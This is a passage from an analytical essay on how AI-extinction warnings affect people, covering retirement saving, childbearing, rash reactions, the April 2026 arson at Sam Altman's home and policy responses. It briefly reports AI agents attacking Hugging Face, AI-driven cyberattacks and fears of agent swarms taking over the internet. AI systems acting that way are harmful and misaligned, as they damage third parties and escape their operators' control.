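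Nate Soares, whose Harvard book talk raised his audience's estimates of the risk, has gone further than the staff in Tobes's story. He has not added to his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for a decade, and he thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. If he is right and the same odds apply to each later decade, a person has less than an 18% chance of reaching a retirement 25 years away. Someone who would otherwise save 10% of their income should then save about 2%, and someone who already has savings might reasonably add nothing. His choice is roughly consistent with his beliefs, so whether it harms him depends on whether they are right, but a reader who puts the risk at 10% would be making a mistake to copy him.

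AI can put people off saving even if they don't expect it to kill them. InternetUA's *Усі загинуть* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Soares's interview, notes that Elon Musk has also questioned the point of saving for old age, though his forecast is fundamentally different from Soares's. Some AI workers have similar reasons. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) reproduces in Chinese Rob Price's Business Insider report about people in Silicon Valley who had stopped saving for retirement or planned to spend their savings within a few years. One said the world would look very different by the time they turned 60. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had less money each year than the year before.

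Price also interviewed an AI safety researcher he called Henry, who saw about a 50% chance that AI would threaten everyone's existence within a few years. Henry had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work, gave a third of his income to AI safety charities, and was preparing a shelter against engineered diseases. He was giving up a great deal, perhaps including the chance of a family. But he made most of these sacrifices to try to prevent the catastrophe, and other people benefit if his work or donations help. He is therefore a poor example of someone whom fear has simply led into bad decisions.

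The same is true of the best-known student, Alice Blair, who started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and told Forbes in 2025 that she had left because she worried she might not live to graduate. According to Landymore, in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, she went to work as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. In the same article, Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate, sympathised with leaving university for a different reason. He expected AI to automate the economy in five or six years, so each year at university would take a year off a short career.

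A 10% risk per decade gives a student much less reason to leave. The chance of surviving the three years to graduation would be about 97%. At the same risk, the average length of a 40-year career would fall to about 32 years, so a degree's lifetime value would fall by around a fifth. That could persuade someone to leave if they already doubted that the degree was worthwhile, but not if they expected it to repay its cost several times over.

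We can't learn much about the general public from these cases. Most of these people work on AI or close to it, and many put the risk far above 10%. Some have friends who have made the same choice, and a well-paid engineer who regrets spending their savings can rebuild them more easily than a nurse could. Reporters also pick out the striking cases, as they do with frightened parents. Even on LessWrong, some members resist the idea of giving up on saving. On November 18, Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, asked whether other members had stopped saving or were working less. The post got two replies within a few hours, both in favour of continuing to save or plan. One was from a member who was trying to be more careful with money because the future looked so strange.

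### Planning for a world that continues

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, thinks AI will very likely wipe out everything of value unless people first solve some extremely hard problems. He still tells anxious readers to make plans that will also work if the world carries on. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, he argues that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for those who think doom is likely and near.

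His main reason is that bringing pleasure forward works badly. He argues that people can enjoy living as if there were no tomorrow for a day or perhaps a month, but over years it feels empty and they come to dread the future they neglected. Each extra dollar spent now brings less enjoyment than the one before, while the damage to an ordinary future keeps growing. Even the shortest forecasts he had seen left enough time for people to suffer from that damage. He adds that being unprepared makes it harder for people to admit a mistake, because they have so much to lose by discovering that the world is going to continue.

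On retirement, he advises people to keep saving most of what they otherwise would. He prefers to call this building up assets, since the money may be useful well before retirement or in a very abnormal future. He points out that Americans can empty a retirement account early for a penalty of 10% of the funds, plus income tax, and that after some years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. People who expect trouble therefore have less reason to avoid these accounts than they may think.

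Mowshowitz thinks that borrowing heavily is a bad plan for almost everybody, though he makes an exception for a mortgage. He is responding to some critics who say that anyone who really believed in doom would borrow heavily and never expect to repay. Someone who borrows money due in 2033 gains little if they mean to repay it, because they have to start preparing now, and if they don't mean to repay it, they are in serious trouble if no disaster has happened by then. Borrowing only makes sense for someone who is very confident about the timing and has a good use for the money, whereas a much smaller probability of disaster is enough to justify warning people about it.

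Mowshowitz also endorses having children. He thinks they make their parents' lives and the world better even if the world then ends, and he would rather exist for a short time than never exist. Readers who think it wrong to create a person who may die young will reject this argument, and calculating the risk cannot settle that moral disagreement. His advice about money needs no such moral premise, but it does rely on his view that living for the moment soon loses its appeal, and he allows that people differ.

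His advice is close to the saving benchmark. He thinks it makes sense to do a few long-postponed things sooner and give fun somewhat more priority, which means scaling back plans for the distant future slightly without abandoning them. He also thinks that people who worry about AI seldom react in proportion to what they believe. Many ignore the risk in daily life, which he considers far from the worst response, while others overreact dramatically. He is describing people he knows or has heard from, and showing how often fear changes plans would require data on large groups.

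### Fear of nuclear war and household saving

The closest precedent for fear affecting pension saving comes from the Cold War. Mowshowitz repeats a well-known story that staff at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that worked on nuclear strategy, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to use them. Like the story from the London party, this one concerns a small group of specialists, but economists have looked for the same behaviour in whole populations.

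In *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982), the economist Joel Slemrod compared private saving in the United States with the Doomsday Clock, on which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Americans saved less when the clock showed a greater threat, and the difference was large and statistically significant. Slemrod did not consider the tests conclusive. Many other things that affect saving changed over the same decades, including inflation, taxes and the age of the population. The clock also records the judgement of experts, who may have been more or less worried than ordinary households.

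Eight years later, Slemrod compared 19 rich countries in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990), using data from 1981 to 1984 and surveys that had asked people directly about war. After allowing for other influences on saving, he found that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where 10% more of the population thought a world war was likely.

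That effect is suspiciously large. Suppose that in a country that saves 10% of its income, a tenth of the population, with average incomes and savings, stopped saving altogether. The national rate would fall by only one point. For it to fall by 4.1 points, those people would also have to spend their existing savings, or people who thought war unlikely would have to save less too. Perhaps fear did spread that widely. But with only 19 countries, a few that happened to have high saving and little fear of war could produce much of the pattern, whatever the reason for their high saving.

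Data on individuals partly avoid this problem. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who said they were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They had also become less thrifty, and they planned to save less relative to what they were saving at the time. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

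This is the best evidence that fear of a catastrophe can change ordinary people's finances, but it compares people who also differed in other ways. Someone who lives for the present may both save little and readily agree that the future looks bleak, and a psychological questionnaire can only partly measure that temperament. Expecting war may also have made it easier for people with little money to accept having no savings.

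In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more fell from 52% at the end of 1983 to 29% by 1989. If those people had taken their own estimates literally, they should have cut their saving by a third or more. Yet Americans as a whole saved a smaller share of their income in 1989 than in 1983, even though the fear was less common. Other influences evidently affected saving more than fear of war did.

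This suggests that widespread fear of AI could reduce retirement saving, perhaps by more than a 10% risk would justify. A household that saves 7% of its income instead of 9% because of the news probably wouldn't say it had changed its plans, and no reporter would write about it. But across millions of households, that would harm society more than a few engineers emptying their accounts. Researchers could detect this by tracking the same workers' retirement contributions before and after September 2026 and separately asking them what they believed about AI.

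### Climate worry and the decision to have children

Climate change offers a better comparison for decisions about children, because researchers have measured both what young people say and what they later do. The best-known survey, *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021), covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries, including Finland and Nigeria. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 75% said the future was frightening. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 39% said they were hesitant to have children, although Daily Sabah reported that this last figure varied widely between countries.

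The respondents belonged to online panels whose members join voluntarily and collect points for answering surveys. They did not know the subject before they started, so anxious people could not choose the survey for its topic. But about a third of those who began did not finish, and some of them may have left because the subject did not interest them. The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey and arranged the data collection but had no role in the analysis. The main difficulty is that a 17-year-old can feel "hesitant" about having children for many reasons and still have them by 35, and nobody followed up with the respondents to find out whether they did.

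The British study *Are environmental concerns deterring people from having children?* (Powdthavee, Oswald and Lockwood, 2024) followed 1,972 childless adults from a large household survey for six years, during which about 24% had a child. At the start, the researchers scored everyone on their green habits, beliefs about their own green lifestyle, and opinions about climate change. They accounted for differences in age, education, income, marriage, health, optimism and mental distress.

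People with greener habits had fewer children. The chance of having a child was 2.5 percentage points lower for each standard deviation (a measure of distance from the average) of greenness. The researchers estimated a 29% chance for someone very unconcerned about the environment in daily life and 19% for a very committed environmentalist. Only 58 of the 1,972 people were at either extreme.

Opinions about climate change, however, did not reliably predict births. The opinion questions, such as whether a major environmental disaster was coming soon and whether climate change was beyond control, come closer to measuring fear than the questions about habits, which included switching off lights, buying recycled paper, taking public transport and flying less. Habits could predict births for reasons other than fear that a child will have a terrible life. Someone who cycles to work may live in a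 small flat in a city, where people often have children later. A person may also avoid both flying and having children to reduce their own emissions. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of opinions, but it gives little support to the idea that believing a disaster is coming keeps people from becoming parents.

Powdthavee and his co-authors suggest that actions may reveal commitment better than words. If so, deep worry might still reduce births among the few people who organise their lives around it. They also stress that their study was not a randomised trial and that they could not tell what happens 20 years later.

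*Do Environmentalists Forgo Parenthood?* (Ivanova and Rüttenauer, 2025) partly answers that last question, using data from the same household survey on about 20,000 people between 2009 and 2022. Among people in their mid-20s to early 30s, environmentalists expected to have slightly fewer children. The difference in who had actually become a parent was larger than the difference in expectations, so stated plans do not always exaggerate what people will do. But the gap in parenthood widened between ages 25 and 35 and then narrowed by 42. Ivanova and Rüttenauer conclude that environmentalists may mostly be postponing children rather than deciding against them.

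German evidence points towards an even smaller effect. *Too worried about the environment to have children?* (Peters, Striessnig and colleagues, 2025) followed people born between 1965 and 2000, using a survey that asked about environmental worry every year from 1984 to 2020. Overall, worry did not significantly predict whether people became parents, when they did, or how many children they had by 40. In the older generations, worried people were less likely to become parents. The researchers suggest the relationship may have changed between generations, though testing many groups separately produces some differences by chance. The survey asked only one general question about the environment, which would have made a weak effect harder to find.

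These studies suggest that surveys of hesitant young people greatly overstate how many will remain childless because of climate worry. If 39% of a generation gave up on children for that reason, the effect would be hard to miss in the British and German data. The surveys covered different people, so we cannot subtract one result from another, but the contrast is large enough that similar answers about AI would be a poor forecast of births.

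Postponing children can still harm people's plans, since some who wait until their late thirties can no longer have a child, or have fewer than they wanted. But waiting has a benefit if the danger will soon become clearer. A 25-year-old who expects to know much more about AI in five years loses little by waiting, while a 38-year-old may lose their only chance to have a child. Timing matters more for AI than for climate change, because people who warn about AI often speak of the next few years, while climate damage builds up over decades.

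### How doomsday believers valued money

People can also say they believe a catastrophe is coming without believing it enough to act. In 2011, a group of economists tested this using a prediction by Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, that the world would end on May 21 of that year. He said God would take the saved to heaven and everyone else would suffer until the universe was destroyed in October. Camping's network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars publicising the date, and news reports described followers emptying bank accounts or winding down businesses.

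In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) reasoned that money payable after May 21 would be worthless to anyone who truly believed this. On two Sundays shortly before the date, they recruited people leaving Camping's Bible study. They also recruited members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco, who also expected a day of judgement but did not claim to know its date. The final comparison covered 23 of Camping's followers and 29 Adventists.

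Each participant saw a sheet with 50 amounts of money, from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather receive in four weeks than have $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the amounts at random. Participants who had circled that amount got a cheque for it that they could cash four weeks later, and the others got a cheque for $5 straight away. Participants did best by answering honestly, because their answers affected only which of the two payments they received.

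The Adventists typically wanted at least $7 to wait, which is normal in experiments of this kind. Of Camping's 23 followers, 22 preferred $5 immediately to any later sum, even $500, and the other would wait for $200. The economists used a model with the same structure as the saving benchmark, in which people weight future spending by the chance that the future arrives. They calculated that someone who turned down $500 must have been at least 98.6% sure that the world would end on the predicted date.

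The followers could have had other reasons for refusing the money. They might not have trusted strangers to pay them in a month, although the Adventists, who heard the same promise, did. They chose privately, so they were probably not trying to impress each other, but even followers with private doubts may have felt that asking for money after May 21 would be disloyal to God. The groups were also very small, and about half of the people who read the consent form declined to take part. Raising the chance that a choice would count from 6% to 50% made no visible difference, but the researchers could easily have missed a difference with so few people.

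The experiment also doesn't show how much the belief harmed the followers in the end. The researchers had promised them anonymity and could not contact them again after May 21. After the prediction failed, believers on an online forum proposed one new date after another, each only a little later than the last. Someone who reacts like that may keep making bad decisions after the original date.

Camping's followers did what they said they would do because they were almost certain and had a date. Most people who worry about AI have neither that certainty nor a date. Someone who believes AI poses a 10% risk over the next decade, spread evenly, should have asked for less than one cent more than the $7 the Adventists wanted for waiting four weeks. The Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day within their lifetimes at about 40% on average, and still made ordinary choices about next month's money.

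The people most likely to make ruinous long-term plans because of AI are therefore those who are nearly certain of doom by a particular year. The 17% of Americans who told Public First that AI could almost certainly destroy humanity may include many such people, but Public First asked whether AI could do this, not whether it will, and set no deadline. To estimate how many Americans resemble Camping's followers, a pollster could ask people to choose between $100 today and $1,000 in 2032.

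## Checking for rash and violent reactions

Someone who saves too little because of AI has years to notice and correct the mistake. Fear can also do harm within days, when a frightened person takes a larger risk to escape a smaller one, or attacks the people they hold responsible. A true warning can cause either reaction as easily as a false one.

### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

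After hijackers crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. Passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) tested whether some of those who stopped flying had driven instead and died on the road. He calls such attacks dread risks, unlikely events that kill many people at once.

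By his figures, driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. A 1,000-mile drive is therefore as dangerous as about 83 such flights, so driving that far was safer only if flying had become roughly 80 times more dangerous than usual.

Nobody recorded how many people drove because they were afraid to fly, so Gigerenzer looked for indirect signs. From January to August 2001, Americans drove 0.9% more than a year earlier. Over the 12 months from October, they drove about 3% more, and then the growth dropped to 0.5%. The post-September increase was at first strongest on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic.

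To estimate the extra deaths, he took the average number of fatal crashes in each calendar month from 1996 to 2000. He added nine a month because 2001 had been running that far above the average before the attacks. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in each of the 12 months after the attacks, by 1,505 in total. Each fatal crash killed 1.06 people on average, which gives 1,595 extra deaths, about six times the 256 people who died aboard the four planes.

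Gigerenzer stresses that this is an estimate, since a study of this kind cannot rule out every other explanation. Extra driving probably can't account for all of the extra crashes. The country normally had around 36,000 fatal crashes a year, so 1,505 more is a rise of about 4%, while driving grew only about two percentage points faster than before the attacks. If each mile was as dangerous as usual, the extra miles explain about half of the extra crashes.

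*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a more serious challenge, made by Su and four co-authors in 2009. They pointed out that between 1970 and 2004 Americans drove an average of 2.91% more each month than in the same month a year earlier, so growth of about 3% was normal. They found no significant national rise in road deaths. Deaths rose only in the Northeast, where drivers also received more citations involving alcohol or drugs. They concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

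Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with figures for each state. After the attacks, monthly driving rose by 27.2 miles per inhabitant, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Driving rose most in states with a lot of highway and many cars per inhabitant, while distance from New York mattered less. Traffic deaths also increased in the states where people drove more.

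Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for time trends, weather and road conditions, and estimated a larger toll of 327 deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total. Gigerenzer's method gives about 112 a month for the last three months of that year. These two careful estimates differ by a factor of three, so the exact toll is uncertain, but most of these analyses suggest that hundreds of people died.

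It matters which explanation is right. If people chose a more dangerous way to travel, telling them how the risks compare could have saved some of them, but it would have helped much less if stress made them drive badly.

Similar attacks elsewhere had different effects. Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people in March 2004. Gigerenzer reports that Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but also drove less, and that fatal road accidents fell. In July 2005, bombers killed 52 people on public transport in London. Ayton and colleagues compared travel there over the following months with forecasts based on other years. People made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than forecast and 10.6% more bicycle journeys. In the second half of the year, 214 (15.4%) more cyclists were hurt or killed than forecast. The true effect may be slightly smaller, because cyclist casualties were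 already a little above the forecast before the bombings. Car casualties did not rise. Only 11% of people working in central London drove there, so few commuters could easily have switched to a car.

### Ending pregnancies after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl nuclear reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986, and radioactive fallout spread across much of Europe. Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues (1987), in *The victims of chernobyl in Greece*, drew attention to women in Greece who had abortions after the accident. A summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, *Psychological Effects* (2013), puts the radiation dose in Greece below 1 millisievert, less than most people receive from natural sources in a year. Abortions nevertheless rose in the month after the accident, and births fell sharply the following January. Researchers estimated from the birth rate that women had ended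 23% of early pregnancies.

A woman who ends a wanted pregnancy because she wrongly believes that radiation has damaged it suffers a serious loss, whatever one thinks of abortion. If the estimate is right, the fear did far more harm in Greece than the fallout.

Births can also fall because couples postpone having children. *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990) reports that Italy's birth rate fell by 7.2% in February 1987, but births rose by 4.8% from April to June. The total for the first half of the year was within 0.3% of the expected number, so most of the missing births had been postponed by a few months. Postponement explains the Greek figures less well, because babies due in the first half of January had already been conceived when the reactor exploded.

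Melikhova (2013), in *Changes in Induced Abortion Statistics in 1986 are not Attributable*, rejects the idea that fear after Chernobyl raised abortion rates. Among 15 affected European countries, Melikhova found a significant rise only in Greece and Slovakia, which both legalised abortion that year. Legalisation can raise official counts simply because women no longer have to hide their abortions. Melikhova found no significant rise even in the five most contaminated regions of the Soviet Union, where people had the most reason to be afraid.

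Legalisation could explain a jump in recorded abortions, but it is a weaker explanation for a sharp fall in births in one month. Some Greek women therefore probably did end pregnancies out of fear, though the 23% figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The evidence from Denmark is also disputed. *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) reports an increase, especially where measured radiation had risen most, and attributes it to public debate and anxiety. Melikhova argues that such studies used unsuitable statistics or ignored long-term trends.

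### When fear leads to rash action

In both the American and the Greek case, people faced a vivid danger and had an easy way to avoid it that was worse than the danger. They also lacked guidance they could trust. Few Americans knew how the risks of driving and flying compared, and a pregnant woman in Athens could not measure her own dose. Hungary, by contrast, had a clear rule that allowed abortion only if the dose to the foetus exceeded 100 millisieverts, and doctors there performed none, according to the Japanese ministry. Because that rule took away the choice as well as providing guidance, the Hungarian case can't separate the effects of guidance and lack of choice.

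The Madrid and London cases suggest that an available substitute matters more than the strength of the fear. People in both cities avoided trains, but most had no convenient alternative that was more dangerous. There are only a few cases here, and researchers studied some of them because they already suspected harm, so the cases are better evidence of how rash reactions happen than of how often they do.

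AI risk meets some of these conditions. Talk of everyone dying is vivid, even though there has been no catastrophe for people to see on television. Guidance is also poor, because experts openly disagree about the danger and no instrument can measure it as a dosimeter measures radiation. But people afraid of human extinction have no obvious substitute to turn to, whereas people afraid of flying can drive. Storing freeze-dried food, as a Chicago columnist's neighbour did, costs money but rarely hurts anyone.

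Some people might still find a harmful substitute. A patient could refuse a medical scan because AI helps read it, or someone could accept a lift from a tired driver rather than take a driverless taxi. Neither choice would make extinction less likely, but a frightened person may want to avoid all AI. Hospitals could check whether more patients refused AI-assisted care after September 2026.

Stress can do harm even when people don't substitute one activity for another. If Su and co-authors are right about 2001, fear can kill people by making them drink more or drive worse. AI warnings could have the same effect, though probably a much weaker one, because the 2001 attacks had just killed about 3,000 people, while the warnings concern something that has not happened. Figures on road deaths and drink-driving for autumn 2026 would be a good place to look for this effect.

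### The attack on Sam Altman's home

People who can't escape a danger may still attack someone they blame for it. Early on April 10, 2026, a man set fire to a gate at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) writes in the federal *Criminal Complaint* that the man had travelled from Texas, and that after the fire he went to OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff heard him say he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

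The accused, who was 20, faces state and federal charges. In state court, he pleaded not guilty on May 5 to attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry 19 years to life in prison (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property and possessing an unregistered weapon. They said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he had meant to change public policy (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*). In July, ABC7 San Francisco (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing. The law presumes him innocent unless a court convicts him.

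Villalobos writes that police found a document on the defendant that opposed AI and the executives of AI companies, called for violence against them, and discussed "our impending extinction". An affidavit like this sets out only enough evidence to justify an arrest, and the defence has not yet answered it at trial. But if the document is his, he gave extinction as a reason in his own words.

The reason a person gives for violence may not be its whole cause. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis, and his parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. The judge ordered an evaluation. According to the Associated Press (2026), Ward also said the defendant had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. Altman thought a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* that week might have played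 a part, SFist (2026) reported, though he also said that fear and anxiety about AI were justified. These explanations are compatible. A person in crisis might fixate on whatever danger he has been reading about, and without AI he might have chosen another target or hurt nobody.

Killing Altman would not have removed the danger the attacker feared. OpenAI would have found another chief executive, and its competitors would have carried on.

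### The dispute over the causes

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, was the safety group closest to the case. The accused had reportedly posted 34 messages on its public chat server over a couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Transformer's essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that people who follow AI closely were generally quick to condemn the violence, while many outside their circles cheered it on social media.

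Transformer suggests that the attack may have been partly a foreseeable result of experts sounding the alarm before they had built a broad political movement that could turn people's fear into lawful action. On this view, a young man who believes that everyone is about to die, and sees nothing useful he can do, may come to see violence as the lesser evil. The remedy would be to involve more of the public and give them better ways to take part.

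The essay supports this by comparing AI risk with climate change. Climate campaigners have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential, yet oil executives have faced less violence than one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is useful, but the two dangers differ in ways that could matter. Responsibility for emissions is spread over thousands of companies and billions of consumers, while people who fear AI can blame a few well-known executives. Few people expect climate change to kill everyone within five years, but someone who expects this of AI may also consider ordinary politics too slow.

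The accused's history only partly fits the claim that he lacked an outlet. He knew of a group that organised lawful protests, and his lawyer says he had campaigned peacefully. But 34 messages over two years is fewer than two a month, which is not much involvement, and he may have thought the protests hopeless. According to Transformer, a San Francisco protest that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Lawful outlets might still prevent some violence, but having one was evidently not enough in this case.

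The praise for the attack also weakens the case for blaming extinction warnings alone. Many social media users had treated the man accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024 as a hero, though extinction warnings played no part in that case. Anger at rich and powerful executives can be enough to make violence popular. However, social media comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and approving of an attack online is very different from carrying one out.

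### Whether less discussion would mean less violence

Very few people who expect a catastrophe become violent. The Politico poll implies that about 46 million American adults think it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. If 20 of them attacked someone, that would be fewer than one in two million. Belief in the danger may contribute to an attack, but it is almost useless for predicting who will commit one.

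Reducing public discussion would affect both how many people expect AI to cause extinction and how likely each of them is to turn violent. Suppose ten million people expect extinction and each has a one in ten million chance of attacking somebody in a given year, for an average of one attack a year. If less discussion halves the number of believers and changes nothing else, the average also halves. But if the remaining five million talk mostly to each other and each becomes three times as likely to attack, the average rises to one and a half attacks a year.

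Discouraging discussion of AI existential risk could raise or lower the risk of violence. Fewer people in a mental health crisis would come across the subject, but those who did would be less likely to hear from sceptics, or from people who take the risk seriously and reject violence. Groups such as PauseAI could hardly condemn attacks in public without discussing AI risk.

The timing of the April attack suggests that quieter public debate might not have prevented it. It came five months before Jacob Coxon's resignation brought extinction warnings to millions of people. The accused had already written online about the danger and spent time in a specialist forum, and he could have done both without heavy coverage in the general news. Public advice to avoid the subject would have been least likely to reach someone like him, who was already absorbed in it.

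Speakers can discuss existential risk from AI without encouraging violence. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. The centre could object to that remark and keep warning about extinction.

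One attack is far too little evidence to estimate a rate. If attacks happen independently and a year contains exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from about one attack every 40 years to more than five a year. A year with no attacks would also be weak evidence, since it is reasonably compatible with an average of up to three a year.

Deciding which attacks to count is also hard. Within two days of the fire, police arrested two other people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection with the first suspect. Counting the shooting as a result of AI fears would double the total for that week but require guessing the motive.

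Even a large change in the rate of attacks would take decades to detect. If public warnings doubled the average from one attack a year to two, researchers would need about 23 years of records from before the warnings and another 23 from after them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the increase from luck. Threats against AI company staff are probably much more common than attacks, so police and company records of threats could show a change sooner. These records would be an imperfect guide, because people who make threats often do nothing further, and some attackers make no threats beforehand.

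## Judging what public attention does to AI policy and the AI industry

Warnings about AI frighten people, and some of that fear does harm. The main reason to accept the harm is that public attention might make a catastrophe less likely. For that to happen, worried voters, customers and employees have to put pressure on governments or companies, which then have to act differently, and AI has to become safer as a result. Any of these steps could fail. Public attention could also backfire, if frightened politicians write bad laws or if talk of superintelligence tempts more people to build it.

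A great deal happened in the weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026, but much of it had begun earlier, so public alarm can't have caused all of it.

### Calls for a slowdown before September

The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in early June for the industry to slow or suspend development. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government that month to require tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. In late July, Sam Altman of OpenAI said developers might have to hold back voluntarily so that society could catch up. Around the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of automated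 AI development.

In July, six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report. The same month, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, told Reuters that a bill he was preparing with Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address "catastrophic risks".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence on September 3, five days before Coxon's post. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that a string of AI-powered cyberattacks prompted the plan. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first state law on how independent auditors assess AI products on September 9, only one day after Coxon's post, so the post can't explain the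 law's contents.

The September warnings therefore did not start the push to slow AI down, but they may have strengthened it. The best evidence for this is who changed course after September 8 and what reasons they gave.

### How AI companies responded

On September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He gives two reasons other than the post. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he was alarmed that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

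Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access so the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access, whatever its rivals did.

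Amodei may have left public pressure out of his account because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the stock market and had little to gain from saying that critics had forced it to act. But his account is supported by the fact that he had been asking for similar things since June. The evidence about OpenAI is similarly mixed. Altman told employees in the week of Coxon's post that the company was open to slowing down, but OpenAI had already said it was slowing parts of model development.

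Even if Coxon did make the companies move faster, the pressure may have come from inside the industry. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so an employer has to take notice when one resigns in protest and colleagues publicly agree, even if the general public never hears about it.

Public attention could matter more for the parts of Amodei's plan that no company can carry out alone. He notes that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Politicians are more likely to offer that support if voters want a slowdown.

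Attention also has to come at the right time. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Amodei thinks pausing made little sense then, because the models were too simple to teach researchers much about how a dangerous system would behave. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a successful public campaign in 2023 would have achieved little, and might have made it harder to ask for a second pause when one would be more useful.

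### How politicians responded

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Democrat Ted Lieu was pushing a bipartisan bill to make developers build a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Democrat Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee on AI, and Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session.

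Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to bring forward a bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

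The bill Sanders and Casar published on September 23 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, gave the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

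The same report contains better evidence that public attention mattered. Possible 2028 presidential candidates had rushed to release AI proposals in the previous few weeks. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI on September 22, and Newsom had just ordered his officials to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Cyberattacks by AI agents had been in the news since at least July, so they don't explain why so many plans appeared in September. Presidential hopefuls have to care what worries voters, and many voters were worried about AI that month.

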